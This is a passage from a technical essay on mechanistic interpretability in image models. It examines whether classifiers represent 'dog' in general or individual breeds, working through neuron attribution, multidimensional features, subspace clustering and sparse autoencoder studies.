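In *HINT*, Wang, Lee and Qi (2022) looked for single neurons that contribute to broad categories. They studied several networks trained on ImageNet's 1000 classes and took the broader categories from WordNet. For each category, they used gradients to find the relevant image positions, then trained a linear classifier to separate activations at those positions from activations for other categories and for background.

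To score a neuron, they repeatedly chose a random subset of the other neurons, scrambled the rest, and measured how much the classifier's output changed when they added the neuron to the subset. This approximates the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among team members. It can give credit to a neuron that is useful only together with others.

In one of the later layers of VGG-19, neuron 445 contributed more than any other neuron to the categories "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore", and it also contributed to "canine". This is the most direct neuron-level evidence that a network trained on narrow labels has neurons that contribute to broader categories. Several neurons contributed to each category, so neuron 445 wasn't a complete detector for any of them. The mammal classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was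 about 0.8 in this layer but only 0.04 in an earlier one.

Neuron 445 might still respond mainly to dogs. Dogs make up most of ImageNet's carnivore categories and a large share of its mammal categories, so a neuron that detected only dog faces could score highly at every level from "canine" to "animal". Measuring neuron 445's average response to each breed, and to cats, bears and birds, would show whether it detects animals, dogs or only a few breeds.

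The scores also ignore sign, because Wang and colleagues averaged the size of the change in the classifier's output. A neuron that counts strongly against a category can therefore score as highly as one that counts for it. Neuron 199 contributed to "mammal", "bird" and "car". The bird classifier also responded to the wheels of cars, which is visual evidence that the overlap was positive in this case.

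Wang and colleagues checked their scores by using the highest-scoring neurons to locate objects. When they used an "animal" classifier to find birds, the top 10% of neurons in a VGG-16 layer located 66.6% of the birds correctly, and the top 80% located 64.8%. In a ResNet-50 layer, the top 10% located 60.2% and the top 80% located 80.2%. The generic category may therefore be concentrated in about fifty neurons in one network and spread over most of a layer in the other. The check shows that the chosen neurons contain information about animals, but not that the network uses them to name a species, because the researchers trained the classifiers separately.

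Alsallakh and colleagues examined neurons more directly, using each neuron's response to every class. They ranked neurons for a group of classes by

relevance = (lower quartile of responses to the group) / (upper quartile of responses to everything else)

In GoogLeNet, some neurons in a later layer could separate wheeled vehicles from other classes, but none in an early layer could. Some neurons that responded to wheeled vehicles also responded strongly to mammals, apparently because of a shared pose. For "devices", which vary greatly in appearance, no neuron responded much more to the group than to everything else. A trained network can therefore have generic neurons for some groups and not for others.

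The measure would distinguish two of the possible codes for dogs. A neuron that responded to every breed would get a high score, while a perfect beagle neuron would get zero because it would be inactive for more than three quarters of dogs.

Automatic labelling can now cover every neuron in a network. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), Dreyer, Berend and colleagues collect the photographs that activate a neuron most, crop them to the relevant part and convert them to lists of numbers with a model such as CLIP, which represents images and text in the same space. They then average the lists and find the closest text label. The average should be close to "beagle" for a neuron whose top photographs are all beagles, and closer to "dog" for one whose top photographs show a mixture of breeds. As with other labels based on top photographs, a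 neuron that responds to many breeds but most strongly to beagles could still be labelled "beagle".

Categories can also fall between "dog" and a single breed. WordNet places the Pembroke corgi under "corgi" and "corgi" under "dog", and *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses this chain to look for parent and child features in learned dictionaries. A neuron for corgis or terriers would be more general than one for a single breed but more specific than one for all dogs.

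### When "dog" is the trained task

The best-known brain neurons for "dog" were found in animals trained to recognise dogs in general. In an experiment published in *Science* in 2001, Earl Miller, Tomaso Poggio and others at MIT trained monkeys to distinguish cats from dogs. They used a computer to blend three cats (a house cat, a tiger and a cheetah) and three dogs (a German shepherd, a pointer and a St Bernard) in different proportions, according to the MIT News article *MIT researchers find individual brain cells 'tuned' to entire categories of information*. The monkeys had to judge whether each image was mostly cat or mostly dog.

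Blended images help distinguish neurons that respond to a category from neurons that respond to its features. An image that is 60% dog is equally different from one that is 40% dog and one that is 80% dog, but only the 40% image is on the other side of the category border. If a neuron detects snouts or ears, its response should change gradually along the whole series. A category neuron's response should change most at the border and be similar for different images on the same side. Miller reported that individual neurons became tuned to the whole category, not only to its features.

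The monkeys had no previous experience of cats or dogs, and they only had to tell one from the other, whatever the breed. A classifier trained on ImageNet must instead distinguish a German shepherd from a St Bernard, and it never has to group all dogs together. The experiment shows that single neurons can learn to represent "dog" when training requires it, but it gives little reason to expect such neurons in a network trained on breeds. For a closer comparison, researchers could train a second classifier with the breed labels merged, as suggested earlier, and test both classifiers' neurons on the same blends.

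## When is a family of neurons a single multidimensional feature?

A curve's angle is a single quantity, yet InceptionV1 has ten neurons for it in one layer. They could count as ten features, one per angle, or as one feature, "curve", whose value changes as the curve turns. Likewise, the neurons in a breed family could be separate features for beagles, pugs and so on, or together form one feature, "dog", with a different value for each breed. Such a feature would need several dimensions. Even an angle needs two, because a single number would have to jump at some point during a full turn to return to its starting value.

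### What lies between two members

In an informal note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah asks what distinguishes one multidimensional feature from several one-dimensional features that occur together. Olah concedes that it is probably always possible to describe a multidimensional feature as several one-dimensional ones, which serve as its coordinates. Continuity would favour treating it as a single feature. For example, if a network represents "midnight on Tuesday" by a point between its points for Tuesday and Wednesday, a list of seven separate day features would leave out the meaning of the positions between days.

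The post also proposes that, in a network that combines features by addition, a multidimensional feature's activation vector should change only in length when the feature is more or less strongly present, and should change direction when its meaning changes. A faint curve would then give a shorter vector than a clear one, and a tilted curve would give a vector that points in a different direction. For dogs, hiding half of a beagle should shorten the vector, while replacing the beagle with a beagle-pug cross should turn it towards "pug".

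Curves pass the continuity test. As a photograph rotates, activation shifts from one curve neuron to the next, and a curve can have any angle in between. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) also supports this, using a sparse autoencoder to find directions that closely match the known curve neurons and others that respond to angles in the gaps between them.

Breeds have no equivalent of rotation, so the natural way to test for a continuous breed feature is to use crossbreeds and morphed images. A researcher could record a layer's activations for images of beagles, pugs and puggles (beagle-pug crosses). If the layer has one continuous breed feature, the activations for puggles should lie between those for the two breeds, with the more beagle-like puggles nearer the beagles.

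A midpoint alone wouldn't show that the neurons form a single feature, because two separate neurons that are each half active also produce one. Better evidence would be other neurons that respond most to the intermediate dogs, as neighbouring curve neurons do to intermediate angles, or later layers that represent the midpoint as a distinct kind of dog. Each morphed image must also show a single animal. Averaging the pixels of two photographs produces a double exposure with both dogs visible, and Klindt and colleagues found that a network's activations for two things together are close to the sum of its activations for each. A midpoint produced by such an image would show only that two features had occurred together.

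### Independent parts and exclusive parts

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) treats this question as a statistical one. It defines a d-dimensional feature as a function that assigns d numbers to each input on which the feature is active. A two-dimensional breed feature would assign two numbers to every photograph of a dog.

A feature is reducible if one can rotate and shift its axes so that its numbers split into two groups, a and b, in at least one of these ways:

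separable: p(a, b) = p(a) · p(b)

mixture: p(a, b) = w · q₁(a) · δ(b) + (1 − w) · q₂(a, b)

Here p is the probability distribution over the inputs on which the feature is active. If the feature is separable, knowing a doesn't help predict b. If it is a mixture, b is zero for a fraction w of the inputs (δ puts all the probability at zero), and the remaining inputs never fall in the same region as those. A feature is irreducible if it can't be split in either way under any rotation and shift, and only irreducible features count as truly multidimensional.

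Engels and colleagues give the latitude and longitude of places as an example of a separable feature. Their example of a mixture is "breed of dog", encoded with one number per breed, only one of which is nonzero at a time.

Real activations never meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues also define two indices that measure how nearly a feature meets them:

separability index: S(f) = min I(a; b)

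ε-mixture index: M(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε · √E[(v·f + c)²] )

I(a; b) is the mutual information between the two groups, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The separability index is the lowest value of I(a; b) under any rotation, so a low index means the feature nearly splits into independent parts. The mixture index uses the direction v and shift c that place as many inputs as possible in a thin band around zero. The constant ε, set to 0.1, determines the band's thickness relative to the typical size of v·f + c. A high index means some part of the feature is often close to zero while the feature as a whole is active. An irreducible feature should therefore have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

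### Beagles and pugs on two axes

Suppose a strict family has two neurons, and we show the classifier equal numbers of beagle and pug photographs. Neuron 1 is active only for beagles and neuron 2 only for pugs, with strengths that vary from photograph to photograph. If we plot one neuron's activation against the other's, every photograph falls on one of the two axes, because none activates both neurons.

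The pair is not separable. Either neuron's activation is enough to identify the breed, so the mutual information is 1 bit, and rotating the axes only increases it. But the pair is a mixture. If v points along neuron 1's axis and c is zero, every pug falls exactly at zero, so the mixture index is at least 0.5. For comparison, if points are spread evenly around a circle, the best band contains only about 22% of them.

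The mixture index rises as the family grows. With 118 equally common breeds and one neuron for each, the beagle neuron is zero for the other 117 breeds, which puts the index above 0.99. A strict one-neuron-per-breed family is therefore 118 mutually exclusive one-dimensional features rather than an irreducible multidimensional feature.

A broadly tuned family may be irreducible, but overlap between the neurons doesn't by itself make it so. Suppose that pugs also activate neuron 1 a little and beagles also activate neuron 2. If photographs of one breed differ only in how strongly they activate the neurons, the beagles lie along one ray from the origin and the pugs along another. A direction at right angles to the beagles' ray still gives zero for every beagle, so the index is still at least 0.5. The index falls only if the gap between the rays is filled, which could happen with crossbreeds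 or with other breeds that share the same plane. If 118 breeds were spaced evenly around a circle, no band could hold more than about 22% of them, even without crossbreeds. An irreducible breed feature therefore requires many kinds of dog to share a few dimensions.

The attribute code described earlier, with separate neurons for ears and coats, can be reduced in the other way. If all four combinations of pointed or drooping ears and long or short coats are equally common, the ear neuron's activity doesn't help predict the coat neuron's, and the separability index is zero. If there are no short-coated dogs with pointed ears and the other three types are equally common, the index rises to about 0.25 bits, even though the network is the same. Both indices depend on the set of photographs as well as the network.

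Engels and colleagues also point out that a normal distribution is separable in any number of dimensions. If breeds formed a bell-shaped cloud around an average dog, with intermediate dogs filling the gaps between breeds, the cloud would be continuous but still reducible. Their definition therefore differs from Olah's criterion. They note that their definition doesn't require continuity, although continuity would lower the mixture index.

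### Circles for days and months

Engels and colleagues studied language models, not image classifiers. They took sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, grouped dictionary directions that pointed in similar ways, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle. Out of 1,000 groups, these ranked 9th, 28th and 15th respectively on a score that combined the two indices. The distance from the circle's centre seemed to represent intensity, as expected from Olah's account of strength and direction.

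They then tested whether models use such circles by asking, for example, which day comes two days after Monday. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions correctly and Mistral 7B answered 31. The researchers moved the part of the model's activation on the circle to another day's position and set the rest to its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activations.

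The continuity test also succeeded. In Mistral 7B, putting "very early on" before a day moved the activation towards the previous day, and "very late on" moved it towards the next. A comparable result for dogs would be a puggle's activation falling between those of a beagle and a pug. But breeds lack the fixed circular order of days, so the weekday result doesn't suggest what shape a breed feature would have.

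Engels and colleagues found few interpretable multidimensional features and couldn't say whether more exist. Their experiments on weekdays and months show that the models use those circles, but because their definitions are purely statistical, a good score on the indices doesn't show that a model uses other features.

### Finding subspaces in image classifiers

Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2022) take a different approach to finding multidimensional concepts in image classifiers. In *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)*, they define a concept as a subspace, the set of all weighted combinations of a few directions. A line through the origin is a one-dimensional subspace, and a plane through the origin is a two-dimensional one. Their 2023 paper, *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, extends the method and adds a measure of how much of the classifier's decision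 the concepts cover.

The method begins with a set of photographs, usually from one class. A layer with 512 neurons and a 14-by-14 map gives 196 lists of 512 activations for each photograph, one list per position. The researchers take a random sample of these lists.

The next step is to group lists that lie in the same subspace. The program writes each list φⱼ as a weighted sum of as few of the others as possible:

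φⱼ ≈ Σ cᵢⱼ φᵢ, with cⱼⱼ = 0

This works because a list can be built from only a few others in the same subspace. In a plane, for example, any list is a weighted sum of any two others that point in different directions. Building a list for a dog's nose should therefore take only a few other nose lists, but many more lists for patches of grass. The program treats |cᵢⱼ| + |cⱼᵢ| as the strength of the link between two lists and separates the lists into clusters by cutting the weakest links.

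The program then finds a dimension and a basis (a set of directions that spans the subspace) for each cluster. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the cluster's members vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. A rule of thumb from 1971 determines how many to keep. The program can then mark where a new photograph contains the concept, using either the angle between a list and the subspace (2022 method) or the size of the list's component in the subspace (2023 method).

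To measure completeness, Vielhaben and colleagues use the last hidden layer, where the rest of the network is just an average over positions and a weighted sum. If φ is the averaged list and w is the list of output weights for golden retrievers, the class's score is φ·w plus a constant. Splitting φ into one part per concept, plus a remainder at right angles to all of them, splits the score exactly. The completeness of a set of concepts is

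η = 1 − |w⊥|² / |w|²

where w⊥ is the part of w at right angles to every concept. If η is 1, the concepts cover every direction that affects the golden retriever score. If η is 0, they cover none.

### Noses, heads and fur

In 2022 Vielhaben and colleagues compared their subspaces with single directions in VGG16, using golden retrievers as an example of a class whose members look alike. Single directions worked fairly well for this class, but two separate directions represented the nose. They did much worse for "basketball", whose photographs are more varied, and missed the ball itself. The researchers also extracted concepts from other animal classes, including five for flamingos: roughly the body, wing feathers, legs, head and neck, and water.

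The 2023 experiments covered ten ImageNet classes, six of them animals: golden retriever, Siamese cat, ox, zebra, hummingbird and tailed frog. The table shows what each method needed, on average, to reach a completeness of 0.5 in a ResNet50 trained with an updated procedure.

| Method | Dimensions per concept | Concepts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse subspace clustering | 44.2 | 4.8 |
| The same, with concepts forced to right angles | 44.2 | 4.8 |
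| k-means (clustering by distance) | 74.7 | 2.7 |
| Single directions from principal components | 1 | 146.7 |

In one photograph of a golden retriever, sparse subspace clustering separated the dog's head from its fur, while the two methods that forced concept subspaces to be orthogonal grouped them together. This is consistent with the idea that a dog's parts have related representations, since making their subspaces orthogonal removes whatever they share.

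All of these animal concepts come from one class at a time, so they show how the parts of a golden retriever vary but not how features change from one breed to another. A test on vehicles in the 2022 paper has a better design for comparing classes. Vielhaben and colleagues extracted four concepts from each of four vehicle classes and four more from all the classes pooled. The wheel concepts had similar subspaces whichever class they came from, and each also marked wheels in photographs of the other classes. The same comparison with four dog breeds could show whether the breeds share a subspace for snouts or each have their own.

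### A convenience of the method?

A clustering program returns clusters even if they play no role in the network's computation, so the subspaces may reflect the researchers' choices more than the network's structure. The 2022 experiments give some support to this objection. Vielhaben and colleagues fixed the number of concepts at five. When they varied it from two to seven for police vans, existing concepts split into finer ones and new ones appeared. An automatic rule for choosing the number gave only two.

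They reply by measuring completeness. This score is computed directly from the network's output weights, so a subspace that doesn't affect the output can't raise it. Chance doesn't explain the results either. The ResNet50's last hidden layer has 2,048 neurons, and 4.8 concepts of 44.2 dimensions cover about 212 dimensions. The expected completeness of a random subspace of that size is 212/2048, or about 0.10, well below 0.5.

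But completeness depends only on the space that all the concepts cover together. Dividing the same 212 dimensions into different concepts would give the same score. In the table, for example, forcing the subspaces to be at right angles to each other left the completeness, the number of concepts and their dimensions unchanged. Yet the researchers found that only one of the resulting concepts contributed much to the network's decisions. Completeness is therefore evidence that the subspaces together contain much of what the classifier uses, but not that "head" and "fur" are the right units.

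The saving in concepts also comes partly from how they are counted. The multidimensional method uses about a thirtieth as many concepts as the single-direction method, but roughly 212 dimensions compared with 147. Whether five broad concepts explain the classifier better than 147 narrow ones depends on whether each broad concept is really one concept or a collection of narrower ones, which is the point in dispute.

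Better evidence for the boundaries comes from a test in which the researchers painted over the image regions belonging to each concept, starting with the most relevant. Accuracy fell more steeply with sparse subspace clustering than with any other method, except those that had put nearly everything relevant into one concept. This suggests that the concepts mark separate regions that matter to the classifier. But the test removes parts of the photograph without changing the subspaces, so it tests where the concepts are and only indirectly tests their dimensions.

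The results also vary with the network, so the method alone doesn't produce them. Three concepts in a ResNet50 with the original training gave higher completeness than 30 concepts in a ResNet50 with updated training. Both networks had the same architecture and were analyzed with the same method, so the difference must come from training.

### Grouping features by rotation

Deciding in advance what puts features in the same family avoids some of the arbitrariness of clustering. In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, Gorton (2024) used rotation and reflection to define families in InceptionV1's mixed3b, the layer with the ten curve neurons.

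Gorton made 32 versions of each ImageNet photograph by rotating it to 16 angles and mirroring each result. Gorton then tracked one point in the photograph through all the versions and joined the layer's activations at that point into one list of 32 blocks. A crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder, learned to predict the whole list from the activations for the original photograph alone. Each feature it learned therefore includes a record of how the layer's activations change as the photograph rotates.

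To compare two features, Gorton rearranged the blocks of one to imitate each of the 32 transformations and kept the highest similarity:

similarity(i, j) = max over g of cos(fᵢ, g(fⱼ))

Suppose one feature detects curves that open upwards and another detects curves that open to the right. Their blocks match after a quarter turn, so their similarity is high and they fall into the same family. Gorton found clusters that largely corresponded to families earlier researchers had proposed by hand. These clusters were more distinct than those from an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The blocks also revealed each feature's symmetry. A curve feature matched itself only after a full turn, while a line feature did so after half a turn.

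This evidence consists mostly of clusters in a two-dimensional map of the features, and such maps can exaggerate the gaps between groups. The method is also harder to apply to breeds. Anyone can rotate a photograph exactly, but changing a beagle into a pug would take an image generator, and the family would then depend on what the generator changed. Gorton suggests extending the method to changes of scale or hue. With that extension, it might find a family of dog neurons that vary by coat colour.

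### Curves as a single feature

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, go further and argue that the ten curve neurons each show only part of a single curve manifold. A manifold here is a smooth, often curved shape with few dimensions, inside a layer's much higher-dimensional activation space. A circle of angles is a simple example.

Fel and colleagues replaced a sparse autoencoder's single directions with blocks, which are small groups of directions that switch on or off together. Their program computes the size of each block's activation, keeps the k blocks with the largest activations and adds up their contributions. The size shows how strongly a concept is present, and the position within the block shows which version of the concept it is. In a block for dogs, the size could show how strongly "dog" is present and the position could show the breed.

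The first test of the method used artificial data made by adding up known shapes, including circles and spheres. Three versions of the method recovered 93% to 97% of the variation in each shape, close to the maximum possible 99%. An ordinary sparse autoencoder recovered about 53%, because it broke the shapes into pieces.

The shapes in a real network aren't known in advance, and larger blocks always reconstruct activations better, so good reconstruction can't show that blocks are the right unit. Fel and colleagues therefore counted the bits needed to record a network's activations to a given accuracy. Blocks save bits because one label switches on several directions. Choosing 10 blocks out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits, whereas choosing 30 single directions out of 3,000 takes about 239. But each larger block also has more coordinates, which take more bits to record. In DINOv3, the total was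 lowest for blocks of two to four dimensions.

They also gave blocks up to 16 dimensions and measured how many the blocks used. The average levelled off at about three, which is some evidence against the objection that the method imposes the dimensions. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 44 dimensions found by Vielhaben and colleagues, who used different networks and divided a whole class into about five concepts, so a concept such as "head" could contain many narrower ones.

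The measure Fel and colleagues used, stable rank, also tends to give low numbers. It divides the total variation by the variation along the strongest axis, so weaker axes count for little. In the curve block, for example, activations trace a closed path as a curve turns through 360 degrees. The researchers broke this path down into simpler loops. One goes round once per turn and has 59% of the variation. Others go round twice (18%) and three times (12%). Each loop needs a separate plane, so the three take up six dimensions. But if each loop spreads its variation evenly over its plane, the strongest axis has 29.5% of the total and the stable rank is only about 3.4.

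The extra loops could help a network distinguish similar angles. Neighbouring points on a simple circle have almost the same direction, and Olah's post suggests that a network may bend a manifold into more dimensions to separate them. With the three loops in these proportions, two nearby angles are about 1.6 times as far apart as on a single circle with the same total variation. A manifold of dog breeds might need similar bends to distinguish Norfolk from Norwich terriers, and a researcher who looked only at the manifold's two or three main dimensions would miss those bends.

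The individual neurons and their ten preferred angles can still matter to InceptionV1's calculations, even if a single block describes the activations more compactly, because the network applies max(0, …) to each neuron separately. Olah leaves open whether a manifold can have an especially natural set of one-dimensional features. If it can, the curve neurons are good candidates for such a set.

### From cabbages to breeds

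The closest example to dog breeds in the work of Fel and colleagues is a block in DINOv3 that covers both cabbage and cauliflower, which are cultivated varieties of a single species, much as breeds are varieties of the dog. When the researchers generated images for a series of points across the block, the images changed smoothly from leafy cabbages to cauliflower florets. Patches of real photographs from the same regions of the block looked similar to the generated images.

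A continuous breed feature might look like this, but the smooth series doesn't by itself prove that the network uses the points in between. Feature visualization can produce an image for any target, including one that no real vegetable reaches. DINOv3 also learned without category labels, and a classifier trained to give beagles and pugs different labels is more likely than DINOv3 to represent them separately.

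Position within a block can also represent a part of an object rather than a kind of object. In a block for rabbit faces, the nose and the eyes occupy different regions. Likewise, a dog block could be multidimensional because it represents different parts of the face, not different breeds.

Fel and colleagues tested blocks on ImageNet's categories, which include dog breeds. For each category, they chose the single block that detected it best. Blocks of several directions beat single directions at every level of sparsity they tried, but the published comparison averages over all the categories. Testing whether one block covers several breeds would require comparing the blocks chosen for beagles, pugs and the other breeds.

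An ordinary sparse autoencoder can hide a manifold by covering it with many narrow directions. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) warns that it may do this instead of learning rarer features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of tiling in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. Individual directions responded to particular stretches of a range such as years, and their tuning curves overlapped like those of a broadly tuned family of neurons.

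Bhalla and colleagues also question grouping directions by similarity, as Engels and colleagues did, because directions that cover different parts of one manifold may not be similar. In a small test on colours, days and temperatures, similarity failed to sort the directions into the right groups, but statistics on how often directions were active together succeeded. When each direction covers its own narrow stretch of a manifold, the directions can be recognised as belonging together because they are rarely active at the same time.

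This sign is ambiguous for dog breeds. Beagle and pug neurons that are never active together could be narrow pieces of one breed manifold or a strict family of separate features. Photographs of purebred dogs may not distinguish the two, but photographs of puggles (beagle-pug crosses) could. On a manifold, puggles should activate neighbouring pieces, or a piece of their own, in a way that follows their appearance. There is no reason to expect this pattern if the features are separate.

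## Do sparse autoencoders find a dog feature or breed features?

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find meaningful directions in a layer without specifying the concepts in advance. From the same activations, an autoencoder can learn one feature for dogs, one for each breed, or both, depending on how many features the researcher allows and how few of them may be active at once. The result therefore doesn't show on its own which of these the classifier has.

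### The training objective

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on another network's activations. Its encoder turns a layer's list of activations x into a longer list z, with one number per feature. Its decoder then tries to rebuild x by adding up one learned direction per feature:

z = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

Each column of W₂ is a feature's direction, and the columns together form the dictionary. For a layer of 528 neurons, a dictionary 16 times as large has 8,448 features.

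Training minimises

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called an L1 penalty, grows in proportion to the total activation, which pushes most features to zero on any given image. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. The directions usually have a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate.

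A common alternative, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activations. In *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) point out that the L1 penalty makes activations too small. With λ = 1, for example, the best value for a feature whose true strength is 5 is 4.5. They also point out that TopK uses the same number of features for a simple image as for a complicated one.

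Neither objective mentions concepts. A dog feature appears only if it helps to rebuild the activations cheaply.

### Three breeds and four dictionaries

A small invented example, with equal numbers of photographs of beagles, huskies and pugs, shows when it does. Every photograph of breed b gives the activations d + e(b), where d is shared by all the dogs and e(b) is specific to the breed. The shared part has length 4 and each breed part has length 3. The breed parts are at right angles to d and point in three evenly spaced directions in a plane, so they add up to zero. Each breed's activations then have length √(4² + 3²) = 5.

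The table compares four dictionaries, ignoring the shrinkage caused by the penalty. The last two columns are averages over the photographs.

| Features available for dogs | Active per photograph | Sum of activations | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One: dog | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Two: beagle, other dogs | 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Three: beagle, husky, pug | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Four: dog and three breed parts | 2 | 7 | 0 |

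If the autoencoder can learn only one feature, the best direction is d. A beagle direction would reconstruct beagles perfectly, but huskies and pugs so badly that the average error would be about 13.1.

A dictionary with three features has one for each breed. Each feature points along d + e(b), so all three directions include the dog part, but no feature is active for every dog. Researchers call this feature splitting. The fourth dictionary separates the dog part from the breed parts and describes the activations equally well, but its feature activations add up to 7 instead of 5. Any positive λ therefore favours the three breed features. TopK with k = 1 also favours them, while k = 2 allows either solution.

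The second dictionary illustrates feature absorption, in which a broad feature stops firing on inputs that a narrower feature covers. Its "other dogs" feature responds to huskies and pugs but not to beagles. In a layer with many more breeds, it would look like an ordinary dog feature. If it also fired for beagles, the error would be the same, but beagles would need two active features instead of one.

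Absorption can be more extreme. Suppose some photographs show a dog whose breed is impossible to make out, so that the activations are just d. The lowest-loss set of four features now consists of the three breed features and a dog feature that is active only for these unclear dogs, because each photograph then has just one active feature and the error is zero. A researcher who found this dictionary might conclude that the network has a detector for mongrels, even though d is part of the activations for every photograph of a dog.

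### Dog features in InceptionV1

The sparsity penalty also affects which features an autoencoder finds in real classifiers. Gorton's *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* examined a neuron that responds to curves at two very different angles. The autoencoder divided it into three features, one for each angle and one that still responded to both. When Gorton raised the L1 penalty in two further runs, the combined feature's maximum activation fell and those of the two separate features rose. The separate features are probably more accurate in this case. But a stronger penalty would also replace a genuine dog feature with breed features, so we can't tell from this trend alone which description is right.

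In another of Gorton's examples, a mixed3b neuron responds to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side. The autoencoder appears to split it into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one at the same angle. A dictionary can therefore contain both a broad feature and a narrower version of it, which resembles the relation between a dog and a breed. Gorton studied only the five early layers, which come before the neurons that detect dog heads.

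Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, continued with mixed4a to mixed4e, the layers that contain most of the known dog neurons. Each dictionary had 16 times as many features as the layer had neurons, and TopK kept 32 features active at a time. To avoid training on backgrounds, Bozoukov used only the ten positions in each ImageNet photograph with the strongest activations, about a billion positions for each autoencoder.

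The features grow more specific from layer to layer. In mixed4b, many respond to animals facing left or right. Two of these feed a feature in mixed4c that responds to animal faces. That feature connects to three in mixed4d, one for dogs with fluffy white fur and two for dogs' legs. The step from mixed4b to mixed4c resembles the neuron circuit that combines left-facing and right-facing heads.

None of these is clearly a feature for dogs in general or for one breed. Samoyeds, Maltese dogs and West Highland terriers all have white fur, and AlexNet's white-dog neuron later became a waterfall neuron, so the colour may matter more than the dog. Bozoukov also describes features in mixed4d and mixed4e, and some dog features, as "species specific", which may mean breeds. But the study gives only examples of features. It doesn't report responses to each breed or compare dictionaries of different sizes,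 so these features could be the result of splitting.

### ImageNet's hierarchy in a vision transformer

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, counted broad features systematically. They studied DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. They trained a separate autoencoder, with an L1 penalty, for each of its 40 layers, using the list of activations that summarises the whole image for each of ImageNet's 1.2 million training photographs.

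For each feature, they listed the ImageNet classes that activate it and found the narrowest WordNet category that contains them all. Then they calculated

coverage = (classes that activate the feature) / (all ImageNet classes in that category)

A feature active for all 118 breeds and nothing else has a coverage of 1, because the narrowest category containing those classes is "dog". If narrower features have absorbed ten breeds, coverage falls to 108/118, or 0.92. Adding a single unrelated class lowers coverage much more. If the feature is active for every breed and also for teapots, the narrowest category includes nearly all of ImageNet, and coverage drops to about 0.12.

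| | Units examined | Coverage above 0.75 | Coverage above 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2's own units | 61,440 | 0 | 0 |
| Random directions | 491,520 | 6 | 6 |
| Autoencoder features | 491,520 | 593 | 479 |

The autoencoders therefore learned far more features that match WordNet categories than chance would produce, though only about one feature in a thousand matches. The result of zero for DINOv2's own units is less informative because these units can be positive or negative and are rarely exactly 0, so almost any class could count as activating them unless the threshold is high. The coverage figures can also mislead because a feature for one class automatically scores 1.

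Olson and colleagues address this last problem for layer 36, where 90 features covered several classes and had a coverage of exactly 1. Examples include features for whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays. In layer 24, most features responded either to one class or to many dissimilar ones.

Dogs are not among the examples, but their absence is weak evidence against a dog feature because ImageNet has 118 dog breeds and only two whale classes. If a broad feature had an independent 1% chance of missing each class, it would cover both whales 98% of the time and all the breeds only 31% of the time. A list of the features with the highest coverage of "dog", including those that miss some breeds, would be more informative.

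### Ten breeds in one dictionary

In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) trained TopK autoencoders on only ten dog breeds, chosen at random from ImageNet. These autoencoders were like those they had trained on DINOv2's last multilayer perceptron, a block of ordinary neurons within the transformer.

Their aim was to compare two kinds of input to the autoencoder. One was the usual list of activations. The other was what they call a centroid, which records how a part of the network responds to small changes in its input. If that part turns inputs x into outputs g₁, g₂ and so on, entry i of the centroid is

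μᵢ = ∂g₁/∂xᵢ + ∂g₂/∂xᵢ + …

Activations can carry information that later layers ignore. Walker and colleagues argue that centroids are less likely to, because they depend on what the network computes from x.

They then trained linear probes to name the breed from the active features. On new photographs the probes did better with centroids than with activations. In a second comparison, the researchers took one test photograph and looked for the six others with the most similar sets of active features, using

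Jaccard similarity = (features active in both) / (features active in either)

With both kinds of input, the six nearest photographs showed the same breed as the first. With centroids, the dogs also held their heads in the same position.

The sets of active features therefore contain information about breed. But features for ears, coats and muzzles could identify a breed together, so this doesn't show that any single feature represents one. The matching head positions suggest that pose also affects which features are active, as it does for InceptionV1's head neurons, but this comparison uses only one set of example images.

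The experiment also can't reveal a feature for dogs in general. Every photograph showed a dog, so the autoencoder could put the shared dog part into its constant term, b₂. In the invented case, setting b₂ = d leaves only the three breed parts to represent. One feature is then active per photograph, the activations add up to 3 and there is no error. Adding photographs of cats and teapots would remove this shortcut. So the training photographs affect whether a dog feature appears, as do the size and sparsity of the dictionary.

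In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, to classify aircraft, and then trained an autoencoder on the activations at each position in its final stage. This design would suit breeds better in one respect, because it starts from a network trained with fine labels. Researchers could apply it to a classifier trained on all of ImageNet to look for dog and breed features together.

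### A parent direction with a shape for its children

Researchers can build the hierarchy into the dictionary instead of hoping that a flat one will contain both levels. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) bases its design on earlier findings about language models and explains it using dogs.

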